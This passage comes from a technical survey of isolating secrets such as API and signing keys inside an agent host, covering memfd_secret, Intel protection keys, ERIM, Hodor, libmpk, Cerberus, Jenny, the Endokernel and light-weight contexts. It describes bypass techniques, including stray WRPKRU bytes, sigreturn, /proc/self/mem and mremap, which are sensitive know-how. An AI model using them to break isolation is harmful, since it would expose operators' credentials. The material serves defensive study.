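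The host must also keep the descriptor from child processes. A forked child inherits it, and it stays open when the child loads a new program unless the host has set the close-on-exec flag. Parent and child then share the same memory, so erasing the key in one erases it in both.

Linux has included `memfd_secret` since version 5.14 and has enabled it by default since version 6.5, although an administrator can still disable it at boot. Developers had worried about performance because the kernel builds the direct map from large pages where it can, and removing a 4 KiB page forces it to split one. In *mm/secretmem*, Rapoport (2023) argued for the new default on the grounds that splitting had a negligible effect on the kernel's access to data. But the outline of an October session at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) cites recent measurements on x86 and arm64 processors that suggest "a more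 nuanced picture", and also raises concerns about power consumption.

Removing a page from the direct map also requires the kernel to flush TLB entries on every core. *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* (Corbet, 2026) describes patches by Brendan Jackman that would group such pages together so that the kernel could allocate them without changing the map each time. In March 2026 the patches were in their second revision and probably needed more work before entering the main kernel.

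Secret pages also count towards the process's limit on locked memory, which is often 8 MiB. That is ample for signing keys, but 16 GiB of model weights would be 2,048 times the limit. Devices that access memory directly, such as network cards and GPUs, may be able to read the pages unless the system restricts them with separate hardware.

The feature has failed silently in the past. On some arm64 systems, `memfd_secret` appeared to succeed but left the memory in the direct map. Roy (2024), in *[PATCH] secretmem*, changed the call to return an error there. Hildenbrand (2024), in *mm/secretmem*, fixed a bug that let a fast version of `get_user_pages` succeed on secret pages. In July 2026, developers were still debating what to do about 32-bit systems with high memory, which is physical memory that the kernel maps only when needed. Rapoport (2026), in *[PATCH] mm/secretmem*, supported disabling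 the feature on those systems because the kernel cannot guarantee that secret pages stay unmapped. A host that uses `memfd_secret` should therefore run a recent 64-bit kernel and check the call's result. If the call fails, the host can fall back on a guarded allocation, which gives the same protection against a buggy parser.

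## ERIM: protection keys with checked entry points

Protection keys, a feature of recent Intel processors, let a host open memory to only one thread and without a system call, unlike `mprotect`. But any code in the process can change its own access rights, so protection keys alone don't stop hijacked code. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that addresses this by checking the program's machine code in advance, so that every instruction able to open the protected memory leads either to trusted code or to the end of the program.

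### Sixteen keys and one register

Each page-table entry holds a four-bit protection key, a number from 0 to 15. A page has key 0 unless the program asks the kernel for a different one. A 32-bit register called PKRU holds two bits for each key. According to Intel's processor manual, setting bit 2i blocks all data access to pages with key i, and setting bit 2i+1 blocks writes to them. An access succeeds only if the page table and PKRU both permit it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* page lists the feature on Intel server processors since Skylake and on client processors since the 11th generation.

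Suppose the invoice host puts its API key on a page with protection key 1 and leaves everything else under protection key 0. While the parser runs, the PKRU register holds 0x55555554, which a kernel patch by Dave Hansen gives as the Linux default. Each hexadecimal 5 is 0101 in binary and blocks access to pages under two protection keys. The final 4 is 0100, which blocks protection key 1 and allows protection key 0. To let trusted code use the API key, the host clears the one bit that blocks protection key 1.

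| Code that is running | PKRU | Last four bits | Access to the API key's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0x55555554 | 0100 | None |
| Trusted code | 0x55555550 | 0000 | Read and write |
| Code that may read the key but not change it | 0x55555558 | 1000 | Read only |

If the parser reads the page while it is closed, the program normally crashes. Each thread has its own PKRU value, so a parser on another thread stays locked out while the host uses the API key. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the same rule applies when the kernel accesses the memory for the program during an ordinary system call such as `read`. A parser that passes the page's address to `write` therefore gets an error, even if another thread has the page open.

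Protection keys restrict only data reads and writes. The processor ignores them when it fetches instructions, so untrusted code can still jump to trusted code. ERIM therefore has to make such jumps harmless.

### An instruction that anyone can run

A program changes PKRU with the instruction WRPKRU, which consists of the bytes 0F 01 EF. According to the Linux manual page distributed by Ubuntu, WRPKRU is "a completely unprivileged instruction", and protection keys are useless against an attacker who can execute arbitrary instructions. A malicious parser only has to put 0x55555550 in the register `eax` and zeros in two others, run WRPKRU and read the API key. Another instruction, XRSTOR, can also change PKRU when it restores saved processor state.

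An attacker who hijacks a benign parser can use bytes that are already in the program. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length and can start at any address. If the attacker jumps into the middle of one, the processor decodes the remaining bytes as a different instruction. For example, an instruction that adds 15,663,375 (EF010F in hexadecimal) to a register stores that number with the lowest byte first, as 0F 01 EF. If the attacker jumps to the first of those bytes, the processor runs WRPKRU.

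One defence is control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program's jumps and returns can go. It slows the whole program, including code that never touches a secret. ERIM instead lets the attacker jump anywhere and ensures that no WRPKRU instruction the attacker can reach is useful to them.

### Call gates

ERIM divides the process into a trusted and an untrusted component. The trusted component's memory has its own protection key, while both components can use the ordinary memory. In the invoice host, the trusted component could be a safebox containing the API key and the functions that use it. The parser and the rest of the agent loop would be untrusted.

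Untrusted code can enter the trusted component only through a call gate, a short sequence of instructions that works as follows:

1. The gate writes the value that opens the trusted memory to PKRU.
2. It goes directly to a designated entry point in the trusted code, which does its work.
3. It writes the value that closes the trusted memory to PKRU.
4. It compares the value it has just written with the correct closing value. If they differ, it ends the program. Otherwise it returns to the caller.

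The comparison guards against an attacker who puts the opening value in `eax` and jumps to the WRPKRU in step 3, skipping the gate's load of the closing value just before it. The memory would open, but the comparison would end the program before the attacker's code could run. A jump to the WRPKRU in step 1 leads only to the trusted function.

A WRPKRU is safe if it is immediately followed by either a designated entry point or a check that ends the program if the trusted memory is open. For XRSTOR, ERIM requires a check that the instruction was not set to load PKRU.

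The gate saves time by not clearing the processor's registers or the stack, so the trusted function has to erase any secrets it leaves there or use a private stack in trusted memory. If the host has several threads, the function needs the private stack, because another thread could otherwise read or alter the shared one during the call. Arguments and results pass through ordinary memory.

If the trusted function returned the host's API key so that the agent loop could put it in a request header, the parser could read it there, so the trusted component would have to build and encrypt the request itself and pass out only the encrypted bytes. The gate accepts calls from any code in the process, so a hijacked parser could still call the request function normally and make the trusted component a confused deputy.

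### Finding and removing stray instructions

Before the program's main function starts, ERIM scans the executable pages for WRPKRU and XRSTOR, including sequences that span two pages. It also intercepts later requests to make memory executable, for instance when the host loads a plugin. Only the trusted component may make such a request, and it scans the new pages first. ERIM doesn't allow a page to be both writable and executable, because an attacker could then add a WRPKRU after the scan.

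An unmodified Linux kernel can support this with a system-call filter that passes each request to a separate tracer process, which reads PKRU to determine which component made the request. The researchers ran their main tests with a faster setup that used a 77-line kernel security module and 26 lines of other kernel changes. Scanning took 3.5 to 6.2 microseconds per page, and 17.7 milliseconds in total for the largest of their 18 test programs.

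If the scan finds an accidental WRPKRU, ERIM has to reject the code or rewrite it. When the three bytes span two instructions, it inserts a no-op between them. When they lie inside a constant, as in the addition above, it can split the addition in two, adding 15,663,374 and then 1. In other cases it changes which register the instruction uses, or computes the constant in a register beforehand.

The researchers searched the code of 204,370 binaries from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 WRPKRU or XRSTOR sequences. Dyninst, a standard tool for analysing machine code, could decode 1,023 of these, and the rewriter removed all 1,023. It could not attempt the other 190 (16%). The researchers didn't know which inputs would make the rewritten instructions run, so they tested the method on two small programs of their own. They had not yet connected the rewriter to a compiler or to ERIM's scanner.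 None of the programs in their performance tests contained an unsafe WRPKRU.

In ERIM's threat model, the untrusted component may contain any bug or be hostile from the start. This covers all three kinds of parser, provided the loader starts ERIM before any of the parser's code runs. The trusted component must have no exploitable bugs, and the kernel and processor must work correctly. The basic design protects only memory, so a parser could still open the file that holds the signing key. The researchers outline an extension in which the kernel denies selected system calls whenever PKRU shows that untrusted code is running. Attackers can also use the operating system to get around the memory protection itself, a problem that *Garmr* (2021) and other later systems address.

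### The cost of switching

On the researchers' 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon processors, changing PKRU took 11 to 260 cycles. The time depends on what else the processor is doing, because it cannot move memory accesses from one side of WRPKRU to the other. At 260 cycles each, 100,000 switches a second use 26 million of the 2.6 billion available cycles, or 1%. At 11 cycles each, they use 0.04%. The paper's claim of less than 1% overhead at this rate therefore holds for all but the slowest switches.

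The researchers then tested ERIM on the web server NGINX. They put the session keys, which encrypt each visitor's connection, in trusted memory together with the AES encryption functions. Four load generators, each simulating 75 clients, repeatedly requested the same file from a server process on one core, and the file size varied between runs. The largest loss was with a 1 KB file, where the server handled 87,022 requests a second without protection and 4.8% fewer with ERIM, which switched about 1.2 million times a second. There was no loss with files of 64 KB or more, because the network was the bottleneck and the processor had time to spare.

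Serving the same cached file repeatedly is an extreme case, so the researchers also served pages from a copy of Wikipedia. Throughput fell from 22,415 to 21,802 requests a second, a loss of 2.7% at 615,000 switches a second. Running up to ten server processes on separate cores did not increase the percentage loss, because changing PKRU on one core doesn't interrupt the others.

The researchers repeated the NGINX test with three other forms of isolation. Light-weight contexts give each compartment its own page table and switch between them through the kernel. VMFUNC is an Intel instruction that switches between page tables prepared by a hypervisor. MPX is a set of Intel instructions that check memory bounds, and a compiler adds these instructions to the untrusted code.

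| Technique | Loss of throughput | ERIM's loss in the same test | Cost of 100,000 switches a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-weight contexts | At least 20%, and over 50% for small files | Up to 5%, emulated | 10.5–18.3% |
| VMFUNC | 7–15% | 2.1–5.3%, emulated | 1.4–1.87% |
| MPX | 15–30% while the processor was the bottleneck | Up to 3.5% | None; the checks slow the untrusted code itself |

ERIM's overhead for 100,000 switches a second was 0.31% to 0.44% in the main NGINX test. The systems that support light-weight contexts and VMFUNC could not use protection keys, so on those systems the researchers replaced each WRPKRU with ordinary instructions that take about as long. On other programs, this emulation came within two percentage points of the real overhead, an error too small to explain the differences in the table. The MPX comparison favours MPX because it leaves out the control-flow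 protection that bounds checks need to withstand a hijacked program.

ERIM substantially slows programs that switch tens of millions of times a second. The researchers used it to protect code pointers, the addresses that tell a program where to continue, so each update to a pointer required a switch. Most benchmark programs slowed only slightly. But omnetpp, a network simulator, switched 89 million times a second and took 144% longer than with the original, weaker protection.

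### A JavaScript runtime and a native library

The experiment closest to an agent with native tools used Node.js, the JavaScript runtime that OpenClaw also runs on, with SQLite, a database library written in C. The researchers wanted to protect the runtime from bugs in the library, so they reversed the roles from the NGINX test and treated Node.js as trusted and SQLite as untrusted. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to trust the whole host and sandbox the PDF parser.

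Node.js and SQLite normally share a stack, so the researchers moved the runtime to a separate stack in trusted memory. When JavaScript code called the database, a gate closed the trusted memory, switched to the ordinary stack and entered SQLite. When SQLite returned, the gate opened the memory again. SQLite also needed its own version of a standard function for copying memory. In total the researchers added 437 lines of code.

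The researchers measured ERIM's overhead with speedtest1, a benchmark supplied with SQLite that has 32 short tests of operations such as selecting, joining, inserting and deleting records. They made each test four times longer, kept the database in memory and averaged 20 runs. They compared the results with those from the same combination of Node.js and SQLite without ERIM.

On average, ERIM made the tests take 4.3% longer. The extra time was below 6.7% on every test with fewer than a million switches a second. Some of the others switched far more often:

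| Test | Switches per second | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 560,257 | 2.28% |
| 161 | 1,019,138 | 2.81% |
| 410 | 5,091,212 | 3.64% |
| 400 | 8,161,584 | 15.42% |
| 100 | 11,183,281 | 12.73% |

The slowdown doesn't rise evenly with the number of switches, since test 400 made fewer switches than test 100 but lost more time. Each switch took 73 to 260 cycles. Switches took more than 100 cycles only in tests with fewer than 2,000 switches a second, because the processor dropped the gate's instructions from its cache between calls.

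A document parser would probably switch much less often than a database. If the invoice host handled ten PDFs a second and called the parser 1,000 times for each, it would make 10,000 calls a second. Even at 260 cycles per call, the switches would take 0.1% of one core.

However, this experiment used a version of ERIM that protects only integrity, so SQLite could not change the runtime's memory but could still read it. The experiment therefore did not test whether the library could steal a secret. A parser with the same rights could copy the API key from the JavaScript heap. In the register example, the parser would run with 0x55555558 instead of 0x55555554.

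Changing that value blocks reads of the memory and doesn't make switches slower. The host would then have to copy each PDF into ordinary memory before calling the parser, and move any other data the parser needs there too. The 4.3% probably doesn't include this copying. The extra work should be small for one PDF per call, but a library that follows pointers into the host's data structures would need more extensive changes.

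Node.js presents another difficulty because its just-in-time compiler turns frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. A hijacked parser can jump to that code even if it is in trusted memory, because protection keys don't affect instruction fetches. If the compiler happened to produce the bytes 0F 01 EF, the parser could use them to open the memory. In ERIM's design, new code stays non-executable until its first use, when ERIM scans it. The program stops if the scan finds an unsafe sequence, unless the compiler has already applied the rewriting rules. The researchers had not yet implemented this support for just-in-time compilers.

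The boundary also works only between the runtime and native code. An OpenClaw plugin written in JavaScript would run inside the trusted component, with access to every secret there. To confine a PDF parser this way, an operator would need one written in C or another compiled language.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues also compiled SQLite to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format whose runtime restricts the library's memory accesses. On the tests with more than 100,000 switches a second, the program took 81% to 193% longer. ERIM's advantage is greatest when the library does a lot of work per call, because ERIM lets SQLite's own instructions run at full speed. The WebAssembly tools dated from 2018, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones perform.

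### More tools than keys

ERIM can also separate several libraries from one another by giving each its own key. An agent host could put the PDF parser under one key, SQLite under another and an image decoder under a third. But there are only 16 keys, at most 15 of which are available because key 0 is the default, and the kernel may reserve others. Libraries that use protection keys themselves also take from these. When no keys are left, a request for a new one fails.

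Supporting more keys in hardware would mean changing the hardware. Park and colleagues calculate that 512 keys would take nine bits in every page-table entry and a 1,024-bit register. Their library, libmpk, instead gives the program any number of virtual keys and assigns the hardware keys to those in use. Suppose a host has 40 tools, each with its own virtual key. When the host calls a tool that already has a hardware key, libmpk only has to change PKRU. Otherwise, libmpk takes the least recently used hardware key, makes the previous tool's pages inaccessible, and assigns the key to the new tool's pages.

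libmpk doesn't take away a page group's hardware key while a thread is using the group. If threads are using all the keys, the next request for a key raises an exception, and the host has to wait or handle the failure another way. A host with 40 tools could therefore run out of keys when many of the tools are busy at once.

Reassigning a key means changing page permissions through the kernel, which protection keys are meant to avoid. When the virtual key already had a hardware key, libmpk changed the rights to a page 12.2 times faster than `mprotect` with one thread and 3.11 times faster with four. It was slower than `mprotect` when fewer than a quarter of requests were for virtual keys that already had a hardware key and libmpk reassigned a key in more than half of the remaining cases.

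libmpk also fixes a problem with reusing keys. When a program releases a key, Linux leaves the key's number on the old pages. If the program later gets the same number for a new tool, the tool can also access those pages, which might hold another tool's credentials. libmpk keeps the hardware keys to itself and records which pages belong to each virtual key.

Park and colleagues used libmpk to protect private keys in OpenSSL by changing 83 lines of code. They then added an over-read bug like Heartbleed and placed a decoy key next to the vulnerable buffer. The program crashed instead of returning the decoy. This test covers a buggy library, but not a hijacked one that runs WRPKRU. libmpk depends on other measures, such as control-flow integrity or call gates, to prevent such hijacking. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues suggested combining libmpk with ERIM, but had not done so.

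### Hodor: stopping the instruction when it runs

Hedayati, Gravani and colleagues (2019) developed *Hodor*, a similar system, at the same time as ERIM to protect fast networking and storage libraries from the applications that call them. Hodor also uses protection keys and call gates, called trampolines in the paper, but it leaves accidental WRPKRU sequences in the program and relies on the processor to detect them.

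A trusted loader scans the program and gives the kernel the address of every three-byte WRPKRU sequence outside the trampolines. The kernel puts these addresses in the processor's debug registers, which programmers normally use to pause a program at a chosen instruction. The processor stops the program before it runs one of these sequences, and the kernel decides whether to let it continue. The processor reacts only if an instruction starts at a listed address, so a sequence inside a longer instruction does not trigger a stop during normal execution.

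Intel processors have four such registers for each thread, so Hodor keeps each page with a listed sequence non-executable until a thread needs it. Hodor then assigns registers to the sequences on that page and makes the pages that previously used those registers non-executable again. If a page has more than four sequences, the kernel checks its instructions one at a time, which is very slow, but such pages are rare. In about 108,000 binaries from the Fedora 29 distribution, the researchers found 121 with one to three sequences and two with five or more.

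Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues believe their rewriting rules can remove any accidental sequence, but Hedayati and colleagues object that a rewriter must first know where each instruction begins. No method can determine this for every program, especially when data is mixed with code. The 190 sequences that Dyninst could not decode support this objection. A developer who compiles the parser from source can largely avoid the problem by having the compiler remove the sequences. Hodor's method is safer for a plugin that arrives only as a binary, because it doesn't have to decode the surrounding code.

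Hodor's measurements support ERIM's finding of low overhead. A call into a protected library and back took 105 cycles with protection keys, 268 with VMFUNC and 577 with a system call that switched page tables. Hodor also protected the in-memory database Silo from a benchmark program that called it. On a workload of very small transactions, up to 2.27 million a second on each core, protection keys reduced throughput by 9.85%, VMFUNC by 27% and page-table switching by 44%. With larger transactions, protection keys reduced throughput by only 1.5%.

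Hodor is harder to deploy than ERIM because it needs a modified kernel. Hodor's published code, from the University of Rochester, requires users to build and boot a modified version of Linux 4.15, while ERIM can run on an unmodified kernel from version 4.6 onwards.

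## Attacks on ERIM and Hodor through the operating system, and the repairs

ERIM and Hodor stop a hijacked parser from running the instruction that opens protected memory. *PKU Pitfalls* (Connor, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) showed that the parser can get the kernel to access the memory instead. In the paper's tests, the same general attacks broke the isolation of both systems. The attacks use intended features of Linux, so they don't require a kernel bug.

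Voulimeneas, Vinck and colleagues (2022) later repeated the attacks in *You Shall Not (by)Pass! Practical, Secure, and Fast PKU-based Sandboxing*, under the assumptions that ERIM and other work in this area share. Under these assumptions, the attacker controls only the untrusted part of the program, for example by hijacking the invoice host's PDF parser with a crafted document.

### One process, one set of rights

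When the parser makes a system call, the kernel looks up the same user account, open files and memory map as when the signing function makes one. Before protection keys, this did no harm because all the code in a process had the same access to memory.

ERIM and Hodor divide a process into trusted and untrusted parts, but the kernel doesn't track this division. It can access all of the process's memory and will do so for whichever part makes the request, so untrusted code can use it as a confused deputy to reach protected memory. Connor and colleagues attribute the attacks to this mismatch between the kernel's security model and that of the isolation systems. Ordinary calls such as `read` and `write` respect the calling thread's PKRU value, so the attacks use less common interfaces.

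### Reading memory through the kernel

Linux has system calls that let debuggers read and write the memory of other processes, and a process can also use them on itself. Linux also presents each process's memory to it as a file, `/proc/self/mem`. Neither the system calls nor the file checks protection keys, so an attacker can use them to read the signing key. The file also ignores page permissions, so an attacker can use it to overwrite code on a read-only page.

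A monitor can intercept these requests and reject any that touch trusted memory. Programs seldom use the debugging calls, so checking them adds almost no overhead. Guarding the file adds more, because the monitor has to check every request to open any file. Connor and colleagues extended the version of ERIM that passes system calls to a separate tracer process. Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues report in *Jenny* that the extended version cut the throughput of the web server NGINX by 60%.

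Schrammel and colleagues add an attack that uses core dumps. Untrusted code can crash the program, wait for someone to restart it, and look for the old secrets in the dump. Disabling core dumps, which libsodium's documentation recommends, prevents this.

Other routes are harder to spot from system call descriptions. Yang, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Endokernel*, searched the kernel's source for the functions that temporarily map a physical page, and worked back to the system calls that use them. One route they found was through a fast way of sending network data without copying it. The kernel checks the program's access during the call, but the network driver may read the page later, after the trusted code has protected it. They had to analyse some of the other uses of these functions by hand, so they may have missed a route.

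The kernel blocks many indirect reads of `memfd_secret` pages, so a host could in principle combine `memfd_secret` with memory protection keys. That would help against attacks that rely on indirect reads, but not against the others.

### Changing the memory map

A protection key protects memory only while it is assigned to the right pages, and the kernel will change a page's key when any code in the process requests it. The simplest attack is therefore for untrusted code to request a new key for trusted pages. Hodor blocks this by giving the kernel the addresses of the trusted memory and refusing changes from untrusted code. Other system calls affect the process's memory map in less obvious ways.

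Schrammel and colleagues found that `madvise`, which programs use to give the kernel hints about memory use, can erase pages regardless of their protection key. The calls that resize the heap can release a protected page and allocate it again without its key. `userfaultfd` lets a program supply the contents of a page when another part of the program first accesses it. These attacks mostly destroy or replace data, but a parser that can replace the signing function's data may be able to influence what that function signs.

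An attacker can also interfere before the trusted code stores the secret. Linux lets a program filter its own system calls, and the filter can make a call report success without doing anything. If untrusted code installs such a filter, the trusted code may ask for a protected page, receive an ordinary one and store the signing key there.

The repair is to record which part of the program owns each page. A monitor then rejects requests from one part to change another's pages, and prevents untrusted code from installing filters and from allocating or releasing protection keys.

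### Code that changes after the scan

ERIM and Hodor scan code before it becomes executable, so an attacker who can change the code afterwards can add a usable WRPKRU instruction. The attacker can do this by writing to a file that is mapped as executable memory, or by mapping the same physical memory twice, once as writable and once as executable, and writing through the writable mapping. An attacker can also place two harmless pages next to each other, without changing their contents, so that the end of one and the start of the next form the instruction. If the program has several threads, one may be able to change a page while the scanner is reading it.

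Voulimeneas and colleagues close these gaps with Cerberus, a framework for building monitors. They had described it a year earlier under the name *Garmr*. Cerberus loads a private copy of each file, so later writes to the file don't affect the program. It scans the boundaries again after memory is moved. It also refuses executable memory that is shared, so some older just-in-time compilers that relied on double mappings would not run under it.

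The researchers also found that ERIM's rewriter worked on Debian 8, which the original experiments used, but not on the newer Ubuntu 18.04. There it left unsafe instructions in the C library, the mathematics library and the dynamic linker, which loads a program's libraries. ERIM then made the affected pages non-executable, and even trivial programs stopped early. If an operator allowed those pages to execute, the programs would work, but an attacker could use the unsafe instructions.

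### Signals

Linux uses signals to notify a program of events such as an expired timer or an invalid memory access. The kernel interrupts a thread, saves its registers, including PKRU, on a stack and starts a handler function. When the handler finishes, the program makes the `sigreturn` system call, and the kernel restores the registers from the stack.

The kernel does not track whether a signal occurred, so untrusted code that can write to the stack can call `sigreturn` itself and choose the PKRU value that the kernel loads. ERIM's scan and Hodor's debug registers do not prevent this because no WRPKRU or XRSTOR instruction runs in the program.

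A protected stack would prevent tampering, but the kernel normally can't write to one when it delivers a signal, because it does so with default memory rights. In a multithreaded program, the attacker can also interfere between the delivery of a signal and the handler's first instructions. Cerberus does not solve this problem, and its paper lists signal attacks as a remaining weakness.

### Two further flaws in Hodor

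Hodor uses debug registers to stop the program at each unsafe instruction. Voulimeneas and colleagues found two ways around this and wrote working attacks for both.

The first attack works because Hodor does not intercept `mremap`, the system call that moves memory to a new address. The debug registers still hold the old addresses after a move, so the processor does not stop when the instruction runs at its new address. Cerberus intercepts the call and updates the registers.

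The second problem is that each thread has its own hardware debug registers, and Hodor sets them only for the thread that loaded the unsafe instruction. Because threads share code, any other thread can run that instruction freely. Cerberus therefore stops relying on debug registers for newly loaded code once a program has more than one thread. Instead, it makes pages with unsafe instructions non-executable and carries out the safe instructions on them in software, one at a time. This is slow, but such pages are rare.

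Hodor's published code also ignores XRSTOR, which Cerberus checks along with WRPKRU.

### Cerberus, Jenny and the Endokernel

All three systems put a monitor between the untrusted code and the kernel, but they put it in different places.

The Cerberus monitor runs outside the protected process and uses the kernel's debugging interface. Because that interface gave no access to the PKRU register, the monitor makes the program run a single instruction that reads it. The value shows whether trusted or untrusted code made the system call. An addition of about 79 lines to the kernel forwards only the calls on a short list to the monitor and lets the rest through. It also blocks access to `/proc/self/mem` in the kernel, which avoids the overhead of sending every file request to the monitor.

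Jenny puts the monitor in the same process. Ordinary Linux filters make this awkward because they don't distinguish between parts of a process, so the kernel would intercept the monitor's own calls too. Schrammel and colleagues judged each existing interception method they compared either insecure or too slow. Their replacement uses a small kernel module that passes decisions to the monitor. Jenny's filters can also be nested, so an agent host could restrict its PDF parser, which could in turn restrict an image decoder.

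The Endokernel, whose designers include Anjo Vahldiek-Oberwagner of the ERIM project, also runs its monitor inside the process. Only code with the monitor's memory rights can make system calls. The monitor passes harmless calls to the kernel, checks or emulates others, and blocks calls it doesn't recognise. It receives all signals on a protected stack, queues them if necessary, and gives each part of the program its own simulated signals. The kernel never restores an untrusted part's registers from a stack that the part can alter.

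A monitor inside the process has to check requests while other threads are running. A thread could ask to open a harmless file, then change the file's name in memory after the check. To prevent this, the Endokernel copies such arguments into its own memory before checking them. Its records can also differ briefly from the kernel's, for instance while a page's permissions are changing. It therefore records the lower of the old and new permissions during the change, so it may mistakenly deny a legitimate request but should not grant an illegitimate one.

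| | Cerberus | Jenny | Endokernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the monitor | Separate process, with a small kernel addition | Same process, with a small kernel module | Same process, with a kernel patch for a signal-delivery bug |
| System calls it handles | 16 named calls and those that create processes or threads; the kernel addition checks file opening | Calls affecting memory, processes, files and signals, with rules for each part | All calls; it passes on, checks, imitates or blocks each |
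| Measured cost | 0.47% on average for protecting OpenSSL keys in three servers | 0–5% on NGINX | Up to about 6% on web servers; 4–55% on file-heavy programs |
| Known exposure | Signals, and races between threads | Some signal states, page-moving calls and races | Side channels, denial of service and bugs in the monitor |

These overheads were measured in different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Voulimeneas and colleagues requested a 4 KB page over a gigabit network. Three worker processes could saturate the network, and a slower processor would not then reduce throughput. With a single worker, NGINX's throughput fell by 1.12%, but results in these tests varied by as much as 2.67% between runs. In a separate test with two workers, NGINX's throughput fell by 6.20% with Cerberus and by 5.72% with the same memory isolation but no monitor, so most of that slowdown came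 from the isolation.

How much the Endokernel slows a program depends mainly on how often the program makes system calls. Its faster versions add 0.5 to 2 microseconds to each call. If the invoice host handled ten PDFs a second and made 1,000 system calls for each, the delay would total at most 20 milliseconds a second, or 2% of one core. SQLite slows down more because it reads and writes many small pieces of data.

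The Endokernel also reduces compatibility. Yang and colleagues ran 1,926 tests that had passed without it, all from a standard Linux test suite, and 78 failed with it. Thirty-three failed because Linux could not change the protection key of a shared memory segment. Another 19 failed because the Endokernel deliberately blocks what they tried to do, such as debugging a process.

### How complete the repairs are

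Yang and colleagues rated four systems against 17 kinds of attack, 12 from earlier work and five of their own. By their count, ERIM prevents none, Cerberus seven, Jenny 12 and the Endokernel all 17. The Endokernel is their own system and they designed the test, and two of the 17 repairs are weaker than a reader would expect from the score. They propose limiting the number of child processes, because an attacker can create many of them to retry an attack that depends on timing. They also recommend turning off Intel's transactional instructions, which an attacker can use to probe hidden code.

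The flaw they report in Jenny matters more than the totals. Jenny changes the kernel so that it switches PKRU when it delivers a signal and switches it back afterwards. But the monitor and the kernel could have inconsistent records of whether a signal was still in progress, and an attacker could use the mismatch to obtain the monitor's memory rights. Schrammel and colleagues had designed Jenny with signal attacks in mind. Two years later, a different team found a way to bypass its protection, much as Connor and colleagues had with ERIM and Hodor.

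Control-flow integrity doesn't remove the need for a monitor. Connor's 2021 dissertation, *Improved Architectures for Secure Intra-process Isolation*, demonstrated an attack that overwrites a program's code in memory without first diverting its control flow. The attack worked against an ideal model of control-flow integrity.

These results are for specific kernel versions. Voulimeneas and colleagues tested Cerberus on Linux 5.3.18, and Yang and colleagues tested the Endokernel on a modified 5.9.8, which was several years old when their paper appeared in 2024. Later kernels may block some of the attacks, and new system calls may allow others. Routine security updates won't necessarily stop attacks that use intended kernel features. Connor and colleagues' attack programs are public, so an operator can run them against the kernel and isolation system that the agent will use.

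### What malicious native code would require

To withstand malicious code, a protection-key design must start early and scan executable pages, as ERIM does, but it must also check every system call according to which part of the program made it. It must cover signals, threads and child processes too. *The Endokernel* (Im, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds that the monitor must either run in each forked child or erase the protected memory that the child inherits.

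The host also needs rules for files and network connections, which memory isolation doesn't restrict. All three systems treat as out of scope side channels such as Spectre, which let code infer the contents of memory it cannot read.

A host can avoid much of this difficulty if the tool needs no system calls. The host could open each invoice itself, allocate the memory and deny the parser everything else. The Endokernel supports this policy for individual parts of a program. Yang and colleagues did something similar with `sudo`, the Linux command for running programs with another user's rights, after a flaw in its argument parser had let attackers take full control of a machine. They changed about 200 lines to put the parser in its own compartment, with access only to the command-line arguments and an output buffer, so that an attacker could at most crash it.

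Im and colleagues object that denying all system calls rules out many useful components. A database must write files, and a plugin for a web service must use the network. With these tools, the signing key would be safe only if a monitor correctly handled a large and changing set of kernel features. An operator who expects malicious code therefore has little reason to rely on ERIM or Hodor as published, and should treat the later systems as research prototypes.

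Connor's dissertation proposes moving part of the protection into the kernel. One set of changes, Xlock, makes Linux enforce its own memory permissions more consistently. Another makes the kernel treat the parts of a program as separate processes, while the program still switches between them without a system call. The kernel could then apply different rights to the parser and the signing function, without relying on a monitor to cover every interface that might fail to distinguish them.

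## Compartments controlled by the kernel: light-weight contexts and Arm POE2

ERIM and Hodor divide a process into parts that the kernel doesn't distinguish, and the attacks on them exploit this. With light-weight contexts, the kernel keeps the parts separate. *Light-Weight Contexts* (Litton, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2016) describes a modified FreeBSD operating system in which one process can have several contexts. Each context has its own page table, its own table of open files and its own credentials (the user account and rights that the kernel checks before granting a request). A thread runs in one context at a time and moves to another by making a system call.

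### A signing key in its own context

Litton and colleagues' example of a protected signing key fits the invoice host well. The host prepares the signing context before it loads the parser:

1. The host reads the key into memory and calls `lwCreate`. The kernel creates a context with a copy of the process's memory, open files and credentials, much as `fork` does, but without a new process or thread. The host allows the new context to map the host's memory.
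2. The host overwrites its own copy of the key. As after a `fork`, this doesn't affect the other copy, which only the signing context can now use.
3. The host calls `lwRestrict` to give up its right to map the signing context's memory. It keeps a descriptor, like the one for an open file, that lets it switch to that context.

The remaining steps happen for each payment:

4. The host writes the payment instruction into a buffer with room for the signature. It calls `lwSwitch` with the descriptor and the buffer's address.
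5. The kernel checks the descriptor and saves the thread's registers. It then replaces the thread's page table, file table and credentials with those of the signing context, and the thread continues from where it last left that context.
6. The signing function calls `lwOverlay` to map the buffer into its own context, writes the signature there and removes the mapping.
7. The signing function calls `lwSwitch` to return, and the host reads the signature from the buffer.

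If the parser reads past the end of a buffer, it can't reach the key, because the host's page table doesn't map the key's page. But the host must erase every other copy it made before step 1, such as one in the buffer it used to read the key file.

The example is short pseudocode, and a real host would need more checks. The host's context still has the rights of its user account, so a hijacked parser could open the key file again. The host therefore has to restrict file access in the parser's context, for instance with Capsicum, a FreeBSD sandbox that the researchers use elsewhere in the paper.

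The signing function also has to check the buffer's address, because `lwOverlay` replaces whatever the signing context had at that address. Without this check, a hijacked parser could pass the address of the signing code and make the signing context run the attacker's code instead. A fixed buffer that both contexts share from the start would avoid this.

Even with these checks, the parser can request a signature on a false payment. *NANOZONE* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) rates light-weight contexts as having no defence against misuse of the switch. The signing context could limit the damage by checking each payee against a list in its own memory.

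### Why the parser can't change its own rights

Under ERIM, any code can run the instruction that changes PKRU, but only the kernel can change the register that selects the page table. Asking the kernel to change page permissions doesn't help the parser either, because the kernel applies the change to the context that made the request.

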